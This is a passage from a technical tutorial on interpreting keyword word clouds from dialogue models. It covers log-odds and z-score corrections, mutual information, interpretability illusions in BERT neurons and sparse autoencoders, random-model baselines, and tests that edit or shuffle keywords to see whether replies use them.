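With a negligible prior, the log-odds for "wheelchair" are very large, but the variance is also large, because 1/0.01 = 100, so the z-score is small. Adding one imaginary occurrence to each list lowers the log-odds from 7.1 to 2.6 and the standard deviation from 10 to 1, so the z-score rises. With the largest prior, all three scores are lower than with the middle one, but "cheap" loses more than "wheelchair" because its 600 imaginary occurrences outnumber its real ones.

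Kessler found the same pattern in film reviews. With a strong prior, "winning", an infrequent word that occurred only in positive reviews, outranked more frequent words that were also associated with praise. He prefers a prior ten times the size of each category, as in the last row of the table. When he set the size as Monroe and colleagues do, the prior suppressed function words such as "and" more strongly, but "fun" and "entertaining" fell below the threshold. The chosen size of the prior can therefore change which word is largest, so anyone who publishes a cloud should state it.

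The analyst must also choose a background text. To compare the responses of chat models, *Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses a background of 10,000 real user prompts, which suits ordinary conversation. Kessler warns that a suitable background corpus can be hard to find and that word frequencies soon go out of date in areas such as politics and technology.

Z-scores have other weaknesses that a word cloud wouldn't show. They grow with the amount of data, so if both lists were 100 times as long with the same proportions, "restaurant" would score about 5.2. The difference would then be almost certainly real but still tiny. If developers test 1,000 keywords that don't really differ in frequency, about 50 will pass the threshold by chance. The variance formula also treats every occurrence as independent. If all 12 occurrences of "wheelchair" came from one long conversation, they would be much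 weaker evidence than if they came from 12 separate conversations. Counting each keyword once per conversation largely solves this problem.

Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, which sets unclear differences to exactly zero. When they applied it to senators' speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the researchers expected no party differences, it left only a few words with very small scores. Developers could use this prior for keyword clouds, because a nearly empty cloud is hard to misread, but it requires much more computation.

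### Which reference to choose

All these comparisons depend on the reference. The model's training keywords, though an obvious choice, are among the least useful for finding out what the model relies on, because a well-fitted keyword head reproduces their counts whether or not it uses the conversation. If developers summed its predictions over the training corpus, nearly every z-score would be close to zero. A gap like the one for "cheap" would suggest that training had stopped too early or that the developers had counted only the top predictions. A lack of gaps is a sign that the head fits its labels, but it isn't evidence about whether the model uses the keywords.

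Separate clouds for each domain are more informative. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of explanations for the behaviour of automated vehicles, compares the words used in each driving situation with those used in all other situations, using log-odds and a prior based on the whole corpus. Developers of the booking assistant could use the same method to compare keywords from hotel conversations with those from all other conversations, then repeat this for each of the other domains. Model B's clouds would all be blank, because it ignores the conversation and its keywords are equally common in every domain. Model A's clouds would show words specific to each domain.

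These clouds may still add little to what the labels would show. The earlier argument about the slope of the loss applies to the weights W_v, which multiply the context vector φ_t, as well as to the bias. For the weights it gives

Σ_t n_t · α_t(v) · φ_t = Σ_t c_t(v) · φ_t

Here c_t(v) is the number of times v occurs among the n_t training keywords at turn t. If a weighted sum of the numbers in φ_t separates hotel turns from all others, the summed predictions match the training counts within the hotel domain too. Separate clouds can therefore show that the model encodes the domain, but otherwise they mostly repeat the vocabulary of the training data.

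The domain mix can also affect the corrected counts through the reference. In the corpus with 60% restaurants, 30% hotels and 10% trains, the reference for hotels is the rest of the corpus, which is 86% restaurants. The hotel cloud would therefore mainly show how hotels differ from restaurants.

*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) measures how strongly words in academic abstracts are associated with human or AI writing. It compares a single benchmark for all publications with separate benchmarks for each combination of country and field, because with a single benchmark, ordinary vocabulary in one field could be mistaken for a sign of AI. The study also gives a weight of one half to a publication that is split equally between two countries but enters the sample through only one of them. Developers could weight MultiWOZ conversations in the same way, so that a conversation about a restaurant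 and a taxi would count half towards each domain.

### Giving every domain an equal share

Developers who want a single cloud can reweight the keywords as if all D domains were equally large:

p_equal(k) = (1/D) · Σ_d p(k | d)

In the earlier example, "cheap" made up 3% of the keywords in the raw cloud and "platform" made up 2%. Giving restaurants, hotels and trains equal shares lowers "cheap" to 1.7% and raises "platform" to 6.7%. "Platform" is then about four times as frequent as "cheap", which matches the ratio of their shares within their own domains.

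Giving each domain an equal share of the cloud removes the effect of the domain mix, but only for domains that the developers have labelled. It also magnifies chance variation in small domains. Each train keyword now counts as much as six restaurant keywords, so a few odd conversations about trains can produce a large word. Words that are common in every domain, such as "book", stay large, and log-odds would handle them better. Equal shares are also no more natural than the original ones, because if most customers want restaurants, a cloud with equal shares would misrepresent the assistant's daily work.

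### Comparing conversations with and without a cue

The most convincing comparison keeps the conversations the same and changes a single detail. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), language models gave feedback on the same school essays with different descriptions of the student, such as "does not meet academic standards" or "exceeds academic standards". The researchers calculated log-odds for the words in the feedback, with a prior based on both sets combined. They kept words that had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 and occurred at least 30 times, and repeated the analysis for each model.

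The differences in wording can't come from the mix of essays, because both sides have the same mix. Developers could likewise run the booking assistant on each conversation twice, once with the user's request for something cheap and once without it, and compare the keywords. If "guesthouse" appeared more often with the request, the keyword head would be responding to that request.

*Marked Pedagogies* measures an effect on the final output, which is the feedback the student reads. Keywords from a keyword head, however, are a side product and could change while the reply stayed the same.

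### How much the conversation determines the keyword

No single cloud shows how far a model's keywords depend on the conversation, but one number can. The mutual information between context C and keyword K is the average of the pointwise scores, weighted by how often each combination occurs:

I(C; K) = Σ p(c, k) · log₂ [ p(c, k) / (p(c) · p(k)) ]

The weighting solves the problem of rare words, because a misspelling that occurs once contributes almost nothing. For a keyword head, developers can compare each turn's predicted probabilities with the average prediction ᾱ(v) over all T turns:

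I = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_v α_t(v) · log₂ [ α_t(v) / ᾱ(v) ]

This formula produces the earlier figures of 0.72 bits for Model A and 0 for Model B.

If each turn belongs to one domain D, the number splits into two parts:

I(C; K) = I(D; K) + I(C; K | D)

The first part is the information that the domain alone gives about the keyword, and the second is the information that the rest of the conversation adds. In the toy corpus with "curry", "pizza" and "taxi", the perfect model's 1.52 bits consist of 0.72 for the domain and 0.80 for the choice between curry and pizza. The model that recognises only the domain has 0.72 bits for the first part and 0 for the second. Printing both parts under a cloud would show readers when a model has learned little beyond the domain.

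The number measures how much the predictions change with the conversation, not whether they are right. A head that confidently mixed up curry and pizza every time would also get 1.52 bits, so developers should also report accuracy.

*Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a related correction for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. It argues that existing ways of describing these features in words have a frequency bias, and so emphasise linguistic patterns over meaning. It instead chooses words from a fixed vocabulary by mutual information.

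### Keeping common words out of the training labels

Developers can also make the correction before training by choosing different keywords as labels. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2022) did this in *KPT* when they prepared a dialogue model to use outside information, such as a passage from an encyclopedia. They used a language model, GPT-2 Large, to calculate the probability of every word in each conversation given everything before it. Leaving out stop words, they kept the 30% of words with the lowest probabilities as keywords. Their dialogue model then learned to write replies from the conversation and the keywords.

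This filter considers context, unlike a list of common words. Once a conversation is about restaurants, "restaurant" is easy to predict and will often drop out. The same word could still become a keyword where it is unexpected. But unpredictable words aren't always informative. In one printed example, the keywords include "CoD", the name of a video game, but also "trying".

The choice of keywords made little difference to the replies. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 100 MultiWOZ conversations and measured how many words, excluding stop words, the models' replies shared with human ones. The score was 41.7 without keyword training, 50.6 with GPT-2's keywords and 51.1 with random keywords. Random keywords did somewhat worse on Persona-Chat and on conversations about Wikipedia articles, although the results varied a lot between runs. Most of the benefit apparently came from practice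 in using supplied words. A model trained with GPT-2's keywords and one trained with random keywords would therefore perform about equally well, even though their word clouds would look different.

The filter also doesn't correct for the mix of domains in the training data. Reddit threads and artificial conversations based on Wikipedia made up about 87% of the training examples, even after Zhu and colleagues cut the Wikipedia conversations from 11 million to 1 million to limit the imbalance.

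Such labels would probably work badly for a keyword head, because the head has to predict keywords from the conversation and this method selects the words that are hardest to predict from it. The head would tend to predict words according to their overall frequencies instead, which would make it more like Model B. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the keywords rather than having the model predict them.

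### Distinctive words that the reply doesn't need

All these corrections find words that are distinctive of a model, a domain or a cue, but a distinctive word may not affect the reply. Model C would have the same corrected clouds and the same 0.72 bits as Model A, although its replies don't depend on the keyword information. Similarly, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found only a relatively weak link between how interpretable their features were and how well those features could steer a language model.

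A corrected cloud can still suggest what to test. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used one in this way. The agent, a language model that carries out tasks step by step, worked in simulated science experiments and on websites. Before each action, a second model forecast the result, and the agent could then change its planned action, though at most steps it didn't. To learn which forecasts made a difference, the researchers compared the words in forecasts that preceded a change with the words in the others.

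They calculated z-scores separately for each environment and sized each word in the cloud by the lower of its two scores. "Fails" scored 48.9 in the science experiments but 14.7 on the websites, so it was sized by the 14.7. "Without" was the largest word, with a lower score of 34.6. Using the lower score prevents one environment from filling the cloud with its own vocabulary. Developers could do the same with the domains of a booking system.

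Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent changes its plans mainly when a forecast warns of failure or lack of progress. "Fails", "error" and "stuck" fit this conclusion, but "description" and "object" were also among the top 20 words. They then had a language model classify 400 forecasts that preceded a change of plan and 400 that did not. It found warnings in 76.8% of the first group and 29.0% of the second.

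Neither result shows that warnings help the agent, so the researchers also tried passing on only the forecasts that contained a warning. In the science experiments, the agent then completed 65.2% of its tasks, compared with 66.7% when it saw every forecast and 54.6% when it saw none. On the websites, it completed 72.9% with only the warnings, 74.1% with every forecast and 72.7% with none. The warnings alone therefore made almost no difference on the websites, although the words in the cloud were distinctive in both environments.

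## Repeating the reading on other texts and on untrained models

"Restaurant" can become the largest word in the booking assistant's cloud for two reasons. Restaurant conversations may dominate the training corpus, in which case the model's weights reflect that mix whatever text it runs on. Or they may dominate the inspection corpus, on which developers run the finished model, and then "restaurant" would be large even if the training corpus were balanced. The two causes are easy to confuse because developers often take both corpora from the same dataset, with the same mix.

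We can separate these sources by comparing Model A, an earlier toy model that uses the conversation, with Model B, one that ignores it. The table gives their summed predictions for "food" and "taxi" over 100 turns.

| Mix in training corpus | Mix in inspection corpus | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 |
| 80 to 20 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 80 to 20 |
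| 50 to 50 | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 | 50 to 50 |
| 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |

A's cloud follows the inspection corpus and B's follows the training corpus, so the two look alike whenever the mixes match.

Running the model on a second corpus changes only the mix of texts used to inspect it. If the words keep their old sizes on the new text, the sizes must come from inside the model. They may not come from the mix of training conversations, because the weights also hold what the model learned from general text before it saw any conversations. An untrained model shows how much of the word cloud appears without any learning. Only retraining on a rebalanced corpus changes the mix of conversations the model learns from, so it is the only direct test of the training corpus's effect.

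### A neuron with three meanings

The best-known warning about inspection corpora comes from a study of BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single positions in that list, which they call neurons, respond to. They fed BERT a large set of sentences, sorted them by the value of one neuron and read the sentences at the top. Researchers normally take whatever those sentences have in common as the concept that the neuron detects. People read word clouds in much the same way, inferring a meaning from the top of a ranking.

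For neuron 221, the researchers started with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps the wording of such questions. The Quora questions alone gave no reason to doubt this interpretation. The researchers then ran the unchanged model on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, where the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences had characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

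To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, also from Wikipedia, and had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences from a single corpus. The annotators noted any property that several of the sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a sum of the 768 numbers with randomly chosen weights), or random picks from the corpus. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held top sentences or random picks.

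| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. But random directions, which BERT's training had not singled out, looked as meaningful as neurons. The patterns also did not carry over from one corpus to another. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

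These rates are based on few judgements. Both annotators saw a pattern in all 14 of the neuron sets from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six from the novels. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others, with one reporting 23 patterns for 40 directions and another reporting 40 for 25. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to people seeing patterns where there are none. This can't be the main cause, because the same annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences.

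### Why the pattern depends on the text

The same direction can pick out unrelated subjects in different corpora. Suppose a context vector has only two numbers, and a conversation's score along the direction is the first number plus a fifth of the second. In a booking corpus, hotel conversations lie near (3, 1) and train conversations near (1, 3). Hotels then score 3.2 and trains 1.6, so a researcher who reads the top conversations will call this a hotel direction. In a corpus of small talk, conversations about sport lie near (4, −3) and those about the weather near (2, −2). They score 3.4 and 1.6, so the researcher would now call it a sport direction. Each label correctly describes the highest-scoring conversations in one corpus, but not the direction itself.

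Bolukbasi and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in BERT's representations of sentences. The four corpora occupy separate regions, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its representation with high accuracy. The top sentences in each corpus therefore come from different regions, even when their activations are similar. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of cases.

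Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, and the researchers attribute the patterns themselves to local coherence, BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest in a given direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other whichever direction the researcher chose. To test this, the team compared the similarities among the top sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. A score of 1 would mean that the two distributions were identical. Sets of top sentences in which annotators saw a pattern scored 0.026 on average, and the others scored 0.010. Both scores are low, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004).

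Some directions have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's value, then checked whether a token became steadily more common or steadily rarer from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-token pairs would show such a trend. Between 23% and 30% did in each corpus, but only 1.9% did in all four, so roughly one in fourteen of the trends found in a single corpus held in every corpus. Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, since four independent trends would coincide in about one pair in 13 million. The tokens whose trends most often held in all four corpora included the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are", which belong to no particular subject.

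A few odd sentences can also dominate such readings. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top sentences for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the questions took up 48% of the top places. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 1%, and even 10%, so these questions don't fully explain it.

### Diverse text and words fixed in advance

One response is to use a more varied corpus. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. One of the two reasons they gave why their approach may avoid the illusion is that their prompts came from The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, books and academic writing. A pattern that holds across several kinds of text is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. For each neuron, they chose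 the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. They tabulate 50 of these sets, and every set contains prompts from at least two parts of The Pile, with most drawing on three to five.

They didn't read each part of The Pile separately and compare the results, which would have been the direct test. Results from a pooled corpus also depend on its mix of texts. In the example with two numbers, adding the small talk to the booking conversations would put sport at the top, with hotels just behind. If the pool held a thousand times as many hotel conversations, some of them would probably score above 3.4 by chance and put hotels back on top. Reading several corpora separately is therefore safer than reading one large mixture. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came only from one kind of text.

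Their other reason applies more closely to keyword heads. They chose neurons whose output weights point to a particular next token, such as "as" or "only", so each neuron's word is fixed before anyone reads a prompt. Similarly, training ties one of a keyword head's outputs to "restaurant", so that output is a score for "restaurant" on any text. BERT's neurons had no words attached, so the reader had to supply all of the meaning.

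Even if the word stays the same, different contexts can trigger it. Neo and colleagues found that one part of GPT-2 activated the neuron for "number" in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", while another part activated it for phone and passport numbers. In a word cloud, both would add to the same entry, "number". A dialogue model might predict "book" because a user wants to reserve a table or because someone is talking about a novel. Developers who inspect the model only on booking conversations will see only the first use.

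### Labels that depend on the text

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations usually get their labels after training, often from a language model that reads the text that activates each feature most. In *VISTA*, White (2024) checked some of these labels on a different kind of text, 200,000 automatically written image captions. The features came from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each feature, White took the 4,000 captions that activated it most and had an image generator draw them as a map, with similar captions close together.

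Feature 9220 had the label "expressions related to legal or financial obligations", but the captions in its map combined two things, as in "a dramatic sunset or sunrise" and "in a medieval or fantasy setting". Nothing in the map was about finance. White suggests that the two kinds of text may differ too much, or that the automatic labelling may have missed a complicated pattern. Contracts also contain many paired alternatives, so the feature might respond to them in both kinds of text, though White didn't test this.

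White's selection rule could exaggerate the mismatch. It always selects the top 2% of captions, which is 4,000, even if the feature barely responds to any of them. A feature that detects debt would still have a top 2% among captions that never mention money. The reading would be more reliable if the map also compared the strength of activations on the captions with those on legal text.

The other two features that White describes in detail fared better. A food label fitted the captions for one well, and a muscle label fitted about 60% of the captions for the other. The remaining captions clustered around words such as "mustache", "mystic" and "mossy", which start with the same letter as "muscle" but are unrelated in meaning.

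A reading can also depend on the text from which a method draws its labels. One example is *LatentLens* by Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Yang and colleagues on messages between agents. It studies vision-language models, in which a small network called a connector turns patches of an image into vectors that a language model can process. Krojer and colleagues compare each of these vectors with those the language model produces for about three million short image descriptions, then label it with the words that produced the five closest matches. GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five words fitted the image for 68% of the vectors, on average over 15 models, compared with 24% and 32% for two older methods that choose single tokens from the model's vocabulary.

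Nouns make up about 45 to 50% of the matches. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the descriptions, which name objects more often than actions or relations. A reader who concluded that the model represents images mainly as objects might just be describing the reference text. The team also tested smaller samples of the descriptions, and a random 1% worked almost as well as the full set (67% of vectors readable, compared with 72%). But a random sample has the same share of nouns as the whole, so it can't reveal this bias, whereas a collection of descriptions rich in verbs could.

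In November 2026 the researchers added a finding that resembles the problem with Model B. In three of the models, a few stored vectors, called "hub neighbours", were the closest match for most image patches, whatever the image showed. When the researchers rescaled each dimension using values from separate inputs, the hub neighbours disappeared, and between 50 and 80% of the vectors were readable at every layer. A keyword that tops the list at nearly every turn is suspect for the same reason.

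### Clusters that match the datasets

The BERT study is also relevant to a recent claim about vectors that no one has turned into words. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents to discuss a question by exchanging six vectors, which carry the reasoning, and a short text with the answer. To find out whether the vectors mean anything, the researchers collected 180 of them for each of five question sets and plotted them using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each question set formed its own compact cluster, and two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variation.

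Mou and colleagues conclude that the vectors "actively encode task-specific semantics" and are organised by meaning instead of surface form. The plot is weak evidence for this because BERT's representations also separate by dataset, although nobody had trained BERT to tell Quora from Wikipedia. Almost any representation that preserves some of its input will do the same if the datasets differ enough in wording.

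These five datasets differ in many ways besides meaning. PubMedQA is full of medical terms, StrategyQA asks for a yes or no, and SocialIQA offers a choice of three answers. The model had also trained on questions from all five. Mou and colleagues report no plot for an untrained model or for simple word counts, either of which might show similar clusters. They could separate meaning from form by putting the same questions in several formats and checking whether the vectors group by question or by format.

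The paper is more cautious elsewhere, calling the clusters indirect evidence in an appendix and describing the vectors as opaque in its limitations section. The agents' accuracy remained stable when the researchers added moderate random noise to the vectors. They attribute this stability to the text that carries the answer. It is therefore unclear how much the agents depend on the details visible in the plot.

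### Explaining models that have learned nothing

Another kind of baseline keeps the text the same and removes the learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
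- the model as it was before any training
- a version in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals
- a similar version that kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised everything else
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They trained autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A large Llama model read the text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. A good score therefore means that the explanation predicts when the feature is active.

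For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Features of the random version, which had learned nothing, were thus about as easy to explain as those of the trained version. The two versions also often had similar standard scores for how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the activations.

The control points to the reason. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and its layers preserve much of that information. Suppose an input vector x is the sum of a few active features, which a matrix D combines according to their strengths z, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

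Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of the same few features in new directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such steps may make the features easier to separate, but they don't determine which effect matters more in language models.

The features themselves did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract. In the random versions it tended to stay low, so a typical feature responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, one responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic explanation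 named a general concept, nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, that fits none of the three. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

This is a serious problem for word clouds in particular, because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to draw and read in a cloud. A cloud of features from a random network could look as clear as one from a trained network, or clearer.

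Some comparisons did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and others in which explanation scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. Their own results partly agree, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low and the gap narrowed as model size increased. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They think the difference may lie in the data. A rare word often marks a particular concept, so text already has structure that an autoencoder can find. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, doesn't necessarily appear in the input so simply.

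In the vision-language study, only 11.7% of the vectors were readable after 100 training steps, compared with 71.3% at the end of training. The networks on either side of the connector were already trained, and the connector had not yet learned to match them. The method of Krojer and colleagues also requires the labels to fit the image, which is harder than finding a label that fits a feature's own activations. How easily a random model passes therefore depends on the test, and developers can't assume the result in advance.

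### Autoencoders with random parts

The tool that produces the labels can be tested in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a fully trained language model, mostly Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline used random, fixed decoder directions, and another used random, fixed encoder weights. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

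The baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.90 on a test of whether automatic descriptions predict when features are active, where guessing would score 0.5. On a test of how well single features identify concepts such as a profession or a programming language, the baselines scored 0.69 and the autoencoders 0.72. The baselines also did about as well when researchers used features to edit the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

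The baseline with slightly movable directions was only partly random, because it could still learn when to activate each feature and the underlying language model had been trained normally. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Full training also had small advantages. Over three runs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. The study therefore doesn't show that training an autoencoder is useless, but a score of 0.90 is much less impressive when an autoencoder with nearly random directions reaches 0.87.

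The same paper tests whether autoencoders can recover known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally count as a good result.

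The three designs found almost exclusively the most frequent features. This is less surprising given that, by calculation, the most common 7 to 9% of features in the experiment account for 50 to 59% of all activations, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its error by learning those and neglecting the rest. Frequency isn't the only problem, though. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs recovered almost none of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK's advantage disappeared on the real language model, where its partly random versions were again competitive.

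For a booking assistant, an autoencoder could add its own frequency bias. It might never learn a feature for a rare subject such as wheelchair access, even if the dialogue model uses that information in every relevant reply. A cloud of feature labels would then omit the subject, and correcting the counts could not restore it.

### Four checks for a cloud of dialogue keywords

Developers can adapt these comparisons to a model with a keyword head. The checks below test only what the keywords depend on, so they can't distinguish Model A from Model C, whose replies don't use the keyword information.

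If every weight in an untrained model is random, including those of the keyword head, the cloud will be a jumble, and any trained model will look good beside it. A fairer baseline randomises everything except the head, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix as Heap and colleagues did, then trains a new head on the resulting context vectors. The summed predictions of the original and new heads both match the training counts, so the two clouds will look nearly the same and can't show what the rest of the model has learned.

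Developers should then compare how well the two heads predict keywords in new conversations. The head on the random network may do better than expected, because the network preserves some information about which words the user typed, and the head can learn that "hotel" in a request often goes with the keyword "hotel". If the trained model does no better, its keywords may reflect little more than this word matching. The difference measures what training contributed if the trained model does clearly better. For a model built on T5 or DialoGPT, a second baseline with the original pretrained weights would show how much of that contribution came from the conversations and how much from general text.

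**Shuffled contexts.** Developers keep the trained model fixed and train a new head, giving each conversation the keywords of another one chosen at random. The keyword counts stay the same, so the cloud does too. But the head can no longer learn any connection between conversation and keyword, so the best it can do is copy the overall frequencies, like Model B. Developers can also shuffle only within each domain, so that a hotel conversation gets the keywords of another hotel conversation. This head can learn which words go with hotels, but nothing more specific.

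The toy corpus has 40 turns about curry, 40 about pizza and 20 about taxis. For new conversations with the same mix, the table gives the lowest possible keyword loss, in bits per keyword, depending on what the context vector encodes.

| Training pairs for the head | Vector encodes nothing relevant | Vector encodes only the domain | Vector encodes the exact keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across the corpus | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
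| Shuffled within each domain | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0 |

All nine cases produce the same cloud of summed predictions over the training corpus, but the losses distinguish them. A drop in loss from the first row to the second means that the vector encodes the domain, and a further drop to the third means that it encodes something more specific. If there is no drop, the keywords are copied frequencies. Developers have to measure the losses on conversations that the head hasn't seen, because a large head could memorise even the shuffled pairs. They should also keep the rest of the model fixed. Otherwise the false pairs would also change the context vectors, and the heads would no longer be comparable.

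The best second corpus to start with is a set of unseen conversations from the original dataset, sampled in new proportions so that the mix of topics changes but the style doesn't. Suppose taxis make up 20% of the training turns and 50% of the new sample. If "taxi" receives 50% of the summed predictions, the keywords reflect the new text, and if it stays at 20%, they reflect the weights. A share of 35% would be halfway, as if the head relied equally on both.

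Next, developers can use a corpus from a different source. This tests more, but the result is harder to interpret, because a head may fail to follow the new mix only because customers phrase things differently. Developers can repeat the blind test from the BERT study on both corpora. For each large keyword, they would pick the ten turns in each corpus where the model gives it the highest probability, hide them among sets of random turns and ask people what each set has in common. If "cheap" goes with requests about price in both corpora, that reading is much safer, but if it goes with price in one and insults in the other, the first reading described the corpus rather than the model. Developers would also need to check the probabilities themselves, since every keyword has ten highest turns even in a corpus where it never fits.

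To test the effect of the training mix directly, developers have to retrain the model on balanced domains and run both versions on the same inspection corpus. They can balance the domains by weighting each turn by its domain. Removing restaurant conversations from MultiWOZ would not work well, because many of them also involve a hotel or a taxi. The weights have to apply to both the reply loss and the keyword loss, or only part of the model will learn from the new mix.

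Some words will change size in any retrained model, so developers also need to train at least one new model on the old mix with a different random seed. In the vision-language study, changing only the seed left the share of readable vectors almost the same, but on average only 2.5 of the five closest words matched those of the original model. A change in the cloud counts as an effect of the domain mix only if it is clearly larger than the change between seeds.

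If the cloud stays the same apart from such variation, the sizes of its words come mainly from the inspection corpus. If "restaurant" shrinks and "taxi" grows on identical conversations, the original sizes at least partly reflected the mix of domains in the first model's training data. Developers can then check which turns changed. A shift confined to greetings and vague openings would be fairly harmless, because the most common domain is a reasonable guess before the user has said what they want. If the shift also appears where the user has plainly asked for a taxi, the original training mix was overriding the request.

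## Changing the keywords to test whether the model uses them

A model uses a keyword if a different keyword would have led to a different reply. Counting how often keywords and replies occur together can't establish this causal link, because the conversation influences both. To test this, a researcher has to change the keyword, keep the conversation the same and see whether the reply changes.

Let P(y | x, k) be the probability that the model gives reply y to conversation x when its keywords are k. If the researcher changes one keyword, so that the list becomes k′, the effect on that reply is

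log P(y | x, k) − log P(y | x, k′)

Suppose the model gives "The hotel has free parking" a probability of 0.02 when "parking" is among the keywords, and 0.005 when "breakfast" takes its place. The log probabilities differ by ln 4 = 1.39. The keyword's effect in that conversation is the average of such differences over the replies the model would normally give, which is the KL divergence between the two sets of reply probabilities. It is zero only if the change affects no reply's probability.

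### Editing the keywords in a bottleneck

In a keyword bottleneck, the researcher can edit the words before the generator receives them. *Generating Informative Dialogue Responses with Keywords-Guided Networks* gives two examples from its system, KW-Seq2Seq. In a conversation about a picnic, the researchers replaced the predicted keywords, which included "forest", "river" and "fishing", with "go", "park", "flowers" and "beautiful". The new reply was about going to the park and enjoying the flowers. For the hotel guest who wanted wake-up calls at 7 and 7:15, they entered "ok", "no", "problem", "on", "time", "good" and "night". In the new reply, the system promised to call on time and wished the guest good night, but didn't mention 7 o'clock.

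All eleven custom keywords appear in the two replies, which would be very unlikely if the generator ignored them. The two examples show that keywords can affect a reply, but not how often they do, and the researchers may have printed their best cases. The researchers also replaced whole lists, so the effect of a single keyword such as "park" is unknown. Every custom keyword suited its conversation, so the examples don't show whether the generator would follow one that didn't, such as "dentist" in the picnic conversation.

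In a larger experiment of this kind in the same paper, the researchers gave the trained model the true keywords instead of its own predictions, and its BLEU-4 score rose from 30.36 to 43.95. The conversations were the same, so the gain must have come through the keywords. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the true keywords come from the human reply that BLEU-4 uses for comparison, so a generator that merely copied them would gain a lot.

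A more useful test for readers of a word cloud would be to swap the predicted keyword lists between conversations at random, which leaves the cloud unchanged. If the replies hardly change, the generator makes little use of the keywords. Swapping lists only among hotel conversations would show whether the generator uses anything in the keywords more specific than the domain.

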